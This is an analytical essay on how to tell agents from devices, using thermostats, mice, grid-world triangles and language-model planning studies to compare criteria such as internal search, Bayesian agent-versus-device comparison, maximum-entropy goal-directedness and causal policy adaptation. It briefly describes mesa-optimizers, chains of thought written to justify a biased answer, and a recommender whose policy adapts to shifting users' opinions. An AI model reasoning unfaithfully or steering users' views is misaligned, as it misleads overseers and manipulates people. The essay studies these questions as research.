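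The route that connects first tends to win the competition, and this rule is less like an objective. In another test, the researchers planted the beginnings of two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, leaving two squares to fill in each. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. In normal play the shorter route usually connects first, which suits a game where every step slightly reduces the reward.

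The researchers found similar structures in four more networks they had trained separately. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, which is reasonable if the way routes compete can count as an objective. The 2019 definition requires an explicit objective, so under it the thermostat with two stored forecasts is a clearer case of an optimizer than this network, although the network solves much harder problems. The explanation also does not cover how the network switches between boxes, or why a small and seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the route.

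### Rhymes and articles

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a model could write a rhyming couplet by improvising the second line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. They translated the model's activations into features, components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

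When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they instead activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time. So the model represented a target word in advance and wrote the line to lead to it. It also had more than one candidate, but the experiments do not show that it compared "rabbit" and "habit" using any objective. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their features may miss some of its plans.

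Results on models with public weights are mixed. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if a representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Amplifying those features fivefold on sentences that a model had got wrong made "an" more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom chose the words before it to fit. The "a"/"an" test shows that a future word influences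 an earlier one, but a model can pass it by planning a single word, without comparing alternatives.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how much the results of probing and intervention can differ. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they patched those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. The other models continued to use information from the word they had to rhyme with.

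*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied Anthropic's intervention to open models. In all seven combinations of model and feature set, intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. This doesn't overturn the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a different model. The method also finds only features that make the model output a rhyming word, so it could miss a plan stored in another form.

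### Search in written reasoning

All these experiments look for search in activations. Reasoning models also write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and the search can be visible there without a probe. A model may list three ways to prove a theorem, try each and reject two, and it may also write down why. Sandmann and colleagues describe the language model in such a system as a policy that guides a search over possible chains of thought.

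But a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Inside the model, one pathway had estimated the total while another computed the last digit. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models biased toward a wrong answer often write reasoning that justifies it. In such cases the answer shapes the reasoning, and any options the text appears to weigh may not have affected the answer.

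Even where the written comparison is real, it is unclear whether it is internal, because that depends on what counts as the system. Each forward pass adds a token to the text, and later passes read it. The search takes place inside the system if the system includes both the model and its text, but if the system is only the network, the network searches by writing to its surroundings.

### Searchers and non-searchers

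The networks in these studies are hard to sort into those that search and those that don't, partly because a network can search on some inputs and not on others. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where Leela's network was most likely to look ahead, and they do not claim that it does so in every position. The middle-sized Qwen-3 models have features for planned words, but far fewer of these features are active on the sentences where the models fail to choose "an", so whether the models plan depends partly on the sentence.

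We could count a network as a searcher if it ever searches. That would cover networks that search on only some inputs, but showing that a network never searches would be very hard. A researcher who finds no search in a large network may have used the wrong probe, features or puzzles. We can rule out search in a thermostat because we can inspect all of it, so the criterion is much easier to apply to the device it was meant to exclude than to a language model.

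## Comparing an agent description with a device description

A criterion based on behaviour alone would avoid the difficulty of searching a large network for plans. *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau and colleagues, proposes one. An observer describes a system's behaviour both as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs (a device description) and as the pursuit of a goal (an agent description), then works out which kind of description predicts the behaviour better. The proposal is meant as a formal counterpart to Dennett's physical and intentional stances. It yields a probability that the system is an agent, which depends on the observer's prior assumptions.

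### Two mixtures and one probability

At each step the system receives an input and returns an output. A device description takes the history so far and assigns a probability to each possible next output. The observer doesn't know which device description is right, so they take a whole set of them, give each a prior weight, and average their predictions. With w_d as the weight of device d, this average is the device mixture:

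M_d = the sum, over all devices d, of w_d × (the probability that d gives to the observed outputs).

An agent description starts from a goal, expressed as a utility function that scores what happens at each step. The observer also needs a model of the environment, because which actions are best depends on their effects. From the goal and the model, the observer computes the best actions at each step. The supposed agent takes one of these with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since the observer knows neither the goal nor the error rate ε, they average over a list of goals and over every ε from 0 to 1, which gives the agent mixture, M_g. Inferring a goal from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

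Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The formula allows only two possibilities, an agent or a device, so a high value means only that the listed goals predicted the behaviour better than the listed devices did.

One reason not to credit a falling stone with a goal is that it is easier to predict its path directly from Newton's laws. Someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path.

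### A triangle in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depends only on what is in the cell ahead and on its last move. This gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. In the agent descriptions, the triangle has four possible goals, one for each balloon.

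The table gives the negative log likelihood of each trajectory, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to it. Lower is better, and a gap of x between the columns means odds of eˣ to one.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
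| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The odds are nearly 300 million to one that the circling triangle is a device, and about 940 to one that the triangle that goes straight to a balloon is an agent. The wall-follower is even more clearly a device than the circling triangle, with a gap of 25.46. (The posterior printed for it in the paper implies a gap of only 17.24, which does not match the likelihoods.) Orseau and colleagues find that a simple reactive rule removes the temptation to say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls. However, avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the numbers show only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon.

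The comparison gives the random case a 0.92 probability of being a device, but neither mixture predicts it well. Assigning each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, which is better than both mixtures.

A goal can predict moves better than a table of responses because it applies to situations the observer has not seen yet. Suppose the device descriptions had a separate entry for every square of the grid. If the triangle never visited the same square twice, it would use each entry only once, before the observer had learned anything about that entry, and the table would predict no better than guessing. "It wants the magenta balloon" predicts a move from every square at once. This is close to Bennett's demand that talk of goals should unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

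### Fixed systems on both sides

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the "knife edge" between device and agent because its device description, "If the temperature is below the set point, start heating", is about as simple as its agent description, "keep the temperature close to the set point". They don't distinguish devices from agents by whether a system follows a fixed rule or adapts.

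Their example of a system that strongly invites an agent description is also fixed. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a policy network that is entirely reactive: it proposes moves directly from the board position. Even without the program's tree search, this network plays at a high level. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. An observer who wanted actual probabilities would still need a way to work out good moves in Go, which is much harder than finding the shortest route to a balloon.

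This criterion can treat a frozen network as an agent whether or not anyone finds look-ahead inside it. Any doubt it raises about the thermostat's agency comes from the simplicity of the thermostat's rule. That reason has some independent support, since it also explains why we don't need to describe stones as wanting things.

### A thermostat in numbers

Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat only informally, but their formulas for the grid can also apply to it. Suppose the sensor gives two readings, cold and warm, and the thermostat can either heat or stay off. The observer sees each reading n times, and the thermostat responds correctly every time.

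For each reading, the device mixture treats the probability of the correct response as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The average probability of n correct responses in a row is then 1/(n + 1). The two readings have separate unknown probabilities, so

M_d = 1/(n + 1)².

For the agent mixture, let there be four equally weighted goals: to keep the room near the target, to keep it away from the target, to make it always warmer, and to make it always cooler. If the goal is to stay near the target, all 2n actions are correct. There is only one unknown error rate, and averaging over it gives 1/(2n + 1). Oddly, the goal of staying away from the target does equally well. The average includes an agent that wants to be away from the target and makes a mistake every single time, and this agent also predicts the thermostat perfectly. The other two goals predict only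 half of the actions and soon contribute almost nothing. So, approximately,

M_g = 1/(2(2n + 1)).

At n = 10, M_d is 1/121 and M_g is 1/42, so P(agent) is about 0.74, rising to about 0.96 at n = 100. If we watch for long enough, we would judge a device that was supposed to be a borderline case to be almost certainly an agent.

But the thermostat's behavior is not evidence that it has a goal. The agent mixture predicts that behavior better because it has one unknown error rate and the device mixture has two. Once the thermostat has responded reliably to cold readings, the agent mixture predicts equally reliable responses to warm ones, while the device mixture has to estimate the error rate for warm readings separately.

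We can remove the difference by using another set of devices, made up of four fixed rules with equal weights and one shared error rate: heat only when cold, heat only when warm, always heat, and never heat. Each of the four goals calls for a different one of these rules, so the two mixtures are identical and P(agent) is exactly 0.5 for any n and any behaviour.

The weights of the goals matter too. Suppose we keep the original device mixture but give the two successful goals a combined weight of 2% instead of 50%, because we think most agents have other goals. P(agent) at n = 10 then falls from 0.74 to 0.10, and at n = 100 it is still only about 0.5.

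A finer sensor helps the agent description for the same reason that new squares did in the grid. With 20 distinct readings, each seen once, a device table with a separate entry for each reading gives the observed behaviour a probability of about one in a million. The agent mixture gives it 1 in 42, so the odds of agency are about 25,000 to one. But that table is a poor description of a thermostat, which is known to have a cutoff. If we allow devices that heat below some cutoff, and match each possible cutoff with a possible target, the advantage disappears again.

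The same thermostat can get a probability of 0.10, 0.5, 0.74 or 0.96 after the same or similar observations, depending on which descriptions the observer allows and how much weight each one gets. This is consistent with the view of Orseau and colleagues, who say that the probability reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the comparison as a threshold criterion.

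### Device programs that contain agents

One way to avoid choosing the set of devices by hand is to include every device that a computer program could describe. Orseau and colleagues consider Ray Solomonoff's prior over such programs, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Short programs therefore start with an advantage, but enough data can overcome it.

Some of these programs, however, are agents. One is an interpreter that reads the description of any agent, works out what that agent would do, and does it. If the interpreter is c bits long, every agent description has a matching device description that is only about c bits longer. M_d can therefore never fall below about 2^(−c) × M_g, and the odds in favour of agency can never exceed about 2^c to one, however long the observer watches. This limit may not matter much in practice, since an interpreter could easily take hundreds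 of bits. It matters more for interpreting the result, because the "device" that matches the agent description is itself a program that plans how to reach a goal.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalises programs for the time they take to run. An interpreter that has to plan is slow, so this prior gives it less weight. But agent descriptions are still not penalised for the time spent planning, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalising goals more heavily, for instance by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ).

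They offer the factor of two only as an example, and their argument gives no reason to prefer it to other values. The obvious way to choose the size of the penalty is to adjust it until the right systems count as agents. If the thermostat is one of the systems used for this, the criterion will be partly fitted to give the desired result, even though the basic idea of comparing descriptions is not.

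### Small choices and lucky rocks

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) interpret the proposal in terms of compression: a system is an agent if knowing its objective lets us describe its behaviour much more briefly. They object that this cannot work for a system with very few possible behaviours, such as one that sets a single switch, because the description of its policy is already about as short as possible and knowing the objective will not shorten it.

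The thermostat with four rules and four goals supports them, since its probability stays at one half. A defender could reasonably reply that this is the correct answer for a thermostat, because a two-line rule leaves nothing for a goal to explain. But Kenton and colleagues illustrate their own definition with a mouse that can only go left or right to find cheese, and a mouse surely doesn't stop being an agent because its maze is very small. A behavioural observer would have to watch the mouse elsewhere too to recognise it as an agent.

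Kenton and colleagues' other objection is that a method that considers only what a system actually does may wrongly count an object as an agent because of luck. For example, a rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, which makes it optimal for reducing the flow of water.

The grid formulas give a result slightly more favorable to Orseau and colleagues than that. Suppose the rock can either block the water or let it through, and the possible goals are less flow and more flow. If the rock blocks the water n times out of n, both mixtures equal 1/(n + 1), and P(agent) remains at one half. If the observer also sees the rock fail to block a wider pipe, the goal of less flow becomes a poor predictor. With ten observations in each pipe, P(agent) drops to about 3 in 100,000.

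The method can therefore exclude the rock only if the observer happens to see it in a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues include such variation by defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects.

### Goals that always fit

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a test of consistency instead of comparing predictions. They assume that we know a machine's internal states and how inputs change them, and ask whether we can interpret those states as beliefs. An interpretation assigns each internal state a probability distribution over hidden facts about the world. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The machine's outputs must also be the best actions, given its beliefs, in some decision problem with rewards and a partly hidden state (a partially observable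 Markov decision process, or POMDP). They then define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation.

A thermostat without a dead zone passes this test. We can read its "on" state as certainty that the room is cold and its "off" state as certainty that the room is warm. We assume a world where the room is equally likely to be cold or warm at each step, the sensor is always right, and the reward is 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone. Every reading then produces the belief that Bayes' rule requires, and every action is the best one. This is close to McCarthy's account of a thermostat's beliefs, but adds a mathematical test.

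Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but don't require them to be true, so the beliefs can be wrong about how real rooms behave. The machine's rule can also stay fixed. Their own example is a machine that stores one number between 0 and 1, updates it by fixed formulas, and switches its output when the number crosses 0.1188.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how easy it is to find a goal that fits a system when only its visible behaviour is considered. An observer attributes to the system a goal, which is for some event to happen, and a belief about what environment it is in. The attribution is permissible if the system acts in the way that would make the event most likely in that environment. McGregor et al. prove that for every deterministic policy there is some goal and environment for which that policy is the only optimal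 one. For example, the environment could be one where any departure from what the system actually does makes the event permanently impossible. A thermostat or a clock can be interpreted as believing that it is in such an environment.

They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour, and say that Orseau and colleagues' approach would need to overcome it. In the mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished in this way even in principle.

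I think the theorem is less damaging than this suggests.

The method of Orseau and colleagues measures how well goals predict behaviour, with a penalty for complexity, rather than whether some goal fits. A description of the world in which any departure from the system's policy is fatal has to contain a complete copy of that policy, so it is at least about as long as a description of the device. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, a goal that relies on such a world therefore has no advantage over the device description. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find such a goal useful, and they list the lack of a way to rank better and worse attributions as a limitation of their framework. But ranking attributions by simplicity again requires a choice of prior, and the thermostat's classification depended on that choice.

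They also defend including thermostats in a theory of agency. They think it is valuable to explain in what sense a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent, even if sceptics are right that it lacks something important.

### Scores instead of verdicts

If the boundary depends on so many choices, it may be better to measure goal-directedness by degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts with a candidate utility function. For each level of success that a system could achieve, the observer constructs the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the system. The observer then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour and compares it with random guessing:

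MEG = the expected total, over all decisions, of ln(probability the best model gives to the action taken) − ln(1/number of options).

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model scores −0.50 and guessing scores −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

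A thermostat with two readings and two actions has the same structure. If it always moves the room toward the target, it also scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. MEG compares the goal only with random guessing. It leaves out the rival device description that made the thermostat a borderline case, so the score is the same even though a two-line mechanical rule would predict the thermostat equally well.

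The thermostat's low maximum score is a partial substitute. The maximum for each decision is the natural logarithm of the number of options, so a choice among 30 options could score up to 3.4. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a decision with few options offers little evidence. But the scores add up over decisions, so a thermostat could still reach a high total because it makes so many.

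MEG also gives lower scores for easy goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid where an agent has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the region was one square, 16.8 when it was three squares and 18.9 when it was four. When they used an algorithm to find the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed toward a narrower goal than the one it had been given.

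Two features of the score matter for the thermostat. First, a system that always does the worst possible thing scores as highly as one that always does the best, like the agent that always errs in the earlier calculation. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance could fix this. Second, the score depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they recommend measuring goal-directedness toward other variables, such as the state of the room.

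Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including those of Orseau and of MacDermott and their colleagues, confuse having a goal with being good at reaching it. They define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the capabilities it has:

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with its capabilities − random performance).

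One study estimated the capabilities of eight language models on small subtasks, such as measuring the height of a block, and then gave them larger tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Most of these models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. They often took too few measurements before building, although they measured more carefully when they only had to report a block's height.

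By this formula, an ordinary thermostat would presumably score 1, because it always uses all the capabilities it has, and so would count as more goal-directed than most of the language models. The measure is useful for testing whether a capable system uses its capabilities, but it cannot serve as a threshold for agency, because a system with almost no capabilities can get the highest score.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) responds to the same problem by looking inside as well.

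The 2026 evaluation combines tests in altered environments with probes that decode a model's beliefs about its surroundings and its multi-step plans from its activations. Researchers can then ask whether a failing agent acted sensibly on mistaken beliefs. This approach loses the main advantage of a purely behavioural criterion, which is that it can be applied without examining the system's internals.

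### Whether there is anything to measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such score can be objective, because it only measures how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their variations on the mouse and cheese example, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is as good as any available to it. They accept that MEG may already handle this case by giving a score of zero to anything that cannot affect the outcome.

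The point about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all of these. Similarly, we could say that the thermostat aims at a room of 68 degrees, a sensor of 68 degrees, or a metal strip bent to a certain angle. We could separate the room from the sensor by holding a candle under the thermostat, which would then let the room go cold. But to separate the sensor's temperature from the strip's angle, we would also have to interfere with the strip.

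Looking inside a system does not automatically settle such questions either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance. This is a weak test of probes because it used raw weights instead of activations, but it illustrates that many different mechanisms can serve the same goal.

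Some attributions of goals are still better than others, because they correctly predict what a system will do in new conditions. Whether they do so does not depend on the observer's taste. The candle example shows that "it wants a warm sensor" describes the thermostat better than "it wants a warm room", even for someone who had only ever thought about rooms.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that behaviour alone is not enough to detect agency, because agency is a capacity that circumstances can hide. The best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck but would probably have won with different cards. An observer who has only the record of that game cannot judge the player's skill.

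## Changing the policy when actions have different effects

Under the causal definition that Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2022, with a journal version in 2023, agency depends on whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. An ordinary thermostat would follow the same rule even if its heater began to cool the room. The definition does not depend on whether a system searches, or on how well a goal predicts its normal behaviour.

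### Variables and their mechanisms

A causal graph has a point for each variable. An arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second with all other variables held fixed. A variable's children are the variables its arrows point to.

Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism, the rule for how the variable depends on its direct causes. They call the original variables object-level variables. In a heated room, the heater's state is an object-level variable, and its mechanism is the thermostat's switching rule. The room's temperature is another, and its mechanism is the physics of how the heater, the walls and the weather affect it.

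Researchers who use causal models often assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The usual example is the effect of altitude on air temperature, which follows the same physical law in every country even though altitudes differ. Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption and allow arrows between mechanisms, because an agent's decision rule can change when other mechanisms do. Methods that assume independent mechanisms can therefore go wrong if agents helped to produce the data, so a definition that helps identify agents is useful beyond the case of thermostats.

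### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse can't see it before choosing. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

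A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese if it goes right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Going left gives only 0.30. Now suppose that the cheese is usually on the left, so that q = 0.1. Going right then gives 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30 and going left gives 0.70, so a mouse that knows about the change will switch. In general, the advantage of going right is

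(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

which is positive when p and q are both above one half or both below it. The mouse should therefore also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it did not choose.

The object-level graph is D → X → U. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of U is the usual location of the cheese. The rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, so arrows run from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D.

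The mouse needs some way to find out what has changed. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it in the same squares repeatedly and letting it adjust its rule based only on earlier trials. A mechanism intervention changes the ice or the cheese in every trial, and the experimenter records the mouse's rule once the rule stops changing. An object-level intervention changes something in a single trial after that point, such as putting the cheese on the left just once. The mouse has no chance to adjust to this change, so its failure to adjust is not evidence against its being an agent.

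### From responses to decisions

The method begins by testing every pair of variables, including mechanisms. The experimenter sets one variable to different values while holding all variables outside the pair fixed. If the second variable changes, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second.

An arrow between mechanisms isn't yet enough to identify a goal. The mouse's rule responds to the ice, but the mouse cares about the ice only because it affects the chance of cheese. To find what a decision is ultimately aimed at, Kenton and colleagues look for terminal edges. Write mech(V) for the mechanism of V, and say that the experimenter cuts V off by changing the mechanisms of all its children so that they ignore their direct causes. An arrow from mech(W) to mech(V) is terminal if it meets two conditions:

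1. mech(V) still responds to mech(W) when W is cut off. For some settings a and b, P(mech(V) | W cut off, mech(W) = a) ≠ P(mech(V) | W cut off, mech(W) = b).
2. mech(V) stops responding to mech(W) when V is cut off. For all settings a and b, P(mech(V) | V cut off, mech(W) = a) = P(mech(V) | V cut off, mech(W) = b).

In both conditions, the experimenter also holds the remaining mechanisms fixed. Condition 1 tests whether W matters for its own sake, and condition 2 tests whether V's rule adapts because of V's effects.

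The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's rule passes. U has no children, so there are no outgoing links to cut. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the cheese's location, and its rule stops responding to that location. The arrow from the ice fails condition 1, because if the mouse's position doesn't affect whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care about slipping.

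A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism and a utility if one leaves it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent, and all other variables are chance variables. In the mouse example, the mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is its utility and the mouse's position is a chance variable.

The results can be less obvious in other systems. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a component called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. The algorithm finds two agents here, rather than treating the actor as part of the critic's surroundings, because the actor's rule responds to the critic's estimates and the critic's rule responds to the actual rewards. The actor adapts to the environment only through the critic, so if the environment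 changes while the critic's rule stays fixed, the actor's rule doesn't change either.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm identifies every decision and utility correctly under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one decision and one utility.
- Every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation where it has to decide, whatever changes the experimenter makes to the mechanisms.
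- An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal edges enter.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The most demanding assumption is that agents always respond optimally. Real mice take time to learn, and people often misjudge probabilities. Agents must also know about a change to respond optimally to it. The algorithm can still give the right answer for an imperfect mouse, as long as the mouse changes its rule in some of the experiments, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

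Without the assumption that agents maximise utility, the algorithm also can't determine what an agent wants. For example, a mouse that hates cheese would always go to the side where it is less likely to find any. Its policy responds to the location of the cheese as reliably as an ordinary mouse's does, so the algorithm draws the same arrows and labels the same variable as its utility. The experiments show which outcome the policy depends on, but only the assumption implies that the mouse is trying to get more of it.

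Under weaker conditions, the algorithm will still find every real decision. The model must include the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and this must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that would alter the best policy, and the agent's policy must be able to respond to them. But the algorithm may then also mislabel a variable as a decision if the variable's mechanism adapts because of the variable's effects.

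The assumption that only decisions have such mechanisms rules these cases out in advance. This is reasonable for a researcher mapping a system known to contain agents, but it does not help decide what an agent is, because the proof assumes that some variables are decisions and others are not. If a very simple controller adjusted its own rule, as some do, we could not use the theorem to determine whether it was an agent or a false positive. We would have to treat the algorithm as the definition of an agent, which would make false positives impossible.

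The assumption about connected groups can fail in ordinary situations. If a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, the algorithm merges them into a single agent. It can also miss an agent. In one example, the first player's move affects only the second player's payoff, while the second player's move affects the first player's payoff. The algorithm classifies the first player's move as chance because no path leads from that move to the first player's own payoff.

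### Reversing the heater

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to the thermostat by supposing that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. In the object-level graph, the sensor's reading affects the heater's state, which affects the room's later temperature, which affects the occupants' comfort. The mechanism of the heater's state is the switching rule. The mechanism of the later temperature includes the heater's effect on the room, which the alteration reverses.

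Suppose it is winter, the set point is 68 and the reading is 67. The thermostat turns the altered heater on, the room cools to 66, and the thermostat leaves the heater on because 66 is also below 68. The room keeps getting colder until the machine can cool it no further. If we repeat this for a thousand days, the rule will still be to turn the heater on below 68. So there is no arrow from the mechanism of the room's temperature to the switching rule. Nor is there one from the mechanism of comfort, since the rule would stay the same if the occupants came to prefer 60 degrees and left the dial alone. Nothing points to the switching rule, and the algorithm finds no decision, no utility and no agent. (Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its designer as an agent, because a designer who knew about the cooling would have built it differently.)

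This verdict depends on the difference between a policy and the behaviour it produces. Suppose instead that the new heater warms the room twice as fast as the old one. The thermostat's actions now have different effects, so it turns the heater off after a shorter time and still keeps the room near 68. Its rule hasn't changed and didn't need to, because the feedback through the room already corrects for the heater's strength. A fixed rule can therefore keep working after some changes in what its actions do, such as a stronger heater, but not after others, such as a reversed one.

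The forecasting thermostat also fails to adapt. Its stored figures still list the heater's effect as 2 degrees of warming, so on a cold day it will choose "heat" and make the room colder. Because it searches, only the criterion based on adaptation excludes it, whereas both criteria exclude the ordinary thermostat.

### The rock and the recommender

A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not grow to fit a wider pipe. The example is a good reason to ask what a system would do in other conditions, but a weaker reason to require that its policy would change. A rock doesn't respond to anything, so it would also fail a much weaker requirement, that a system's output depend on the state of whatever it affects. A thermostat meets that requirement because it runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window. Someone could therefore accept everything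 Kenton and colleagues infer from the rock and still count the thermostat as an agent.

Their discussion of recommender systems supports the stricter requirement better. A system that recommends videos may push people toward extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. In 2021, Everitt, who also helped write the causal definition, and others proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The system should then have no incentive to change anybody's opinions, and the object-level graph seems to confirm this.

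Kenton and colleagues note that the answer depends on where the model came from. Developers commonly fit such a model to data from past users. If people began to react differently to recommended videos, the new data would change the model's predictions, which would change the policy that training produces. The mechanism that determines people's later opinions therefore affects the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that under this interpretation the system influences people in a goal-directed way, because its policy adapts to how people respond to its influence.

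Many systems change people's opinions as a side effect, and it matters a lot which ones have policies that depend on doing so. Checking only whether a system's output responds to the user would miss this difference. This is a reason to care about policy changes in particular, whether or not we also want to exclude thermostats.

### What counts as informing a system

The argument for the definition starts from Dennett's idea that an agent's outputs are moved by reasons. An agent chooses an action because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it wants, so it would choose differently if it expected the action to do something else. A system that would act the same way no matter what its actions did can't be acting for the sake of their effects.

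But this argument is about what an agent expects, and the experiments change the world. A mouse that hasn't discovered that the cheese has moved will keep going right, with as good a reason as before. So Kenton and colleagues have to add that the mouse is aware of the change, and that people adapt when suitably informed. We can tell people about a change, and the mouse can learn about it from repeated trials, but it is less clear what would count as informing a machine.

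If any intervention that leads to a suitable change counts as informing the system, the test excludes nothing. An engineer could "inform" the thermostat about the reversed heater by rewiring it to switch on above the set point. If information must instead arrive through the system's existing inputs, the test excludes the thermostat, which keeps its rule even though its readings fall whenever the heater is on. A person with only a thermometer and a switch would probably work out the problem from the same evidence within an hour. The narrower interpretation seems better because it requires the system itself to adapt.

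The thermostat that stores forecasts is harder to classify. Its sensor can't correct its figures, but an engineer could type in new ones, so that "heat" now lowers the forecast by 2 degrees and "off" raises it by 2. The device would then run the machine whenever

|T − 2 − S| < |T + 2 − S|,

which is true exactly when the reading T is above the set point S. The engineer corrected only a statement about the heater, and the device worked out the new rule itself. That is much closer to informing it than rewiring would be. Anyone who accepts that a person can simply be told about the heater needs a reason not to accept the typed correction. If we accept it, this trivial device is an agent and an ordinary thermostat is not, although the two behave identically in every normal house.

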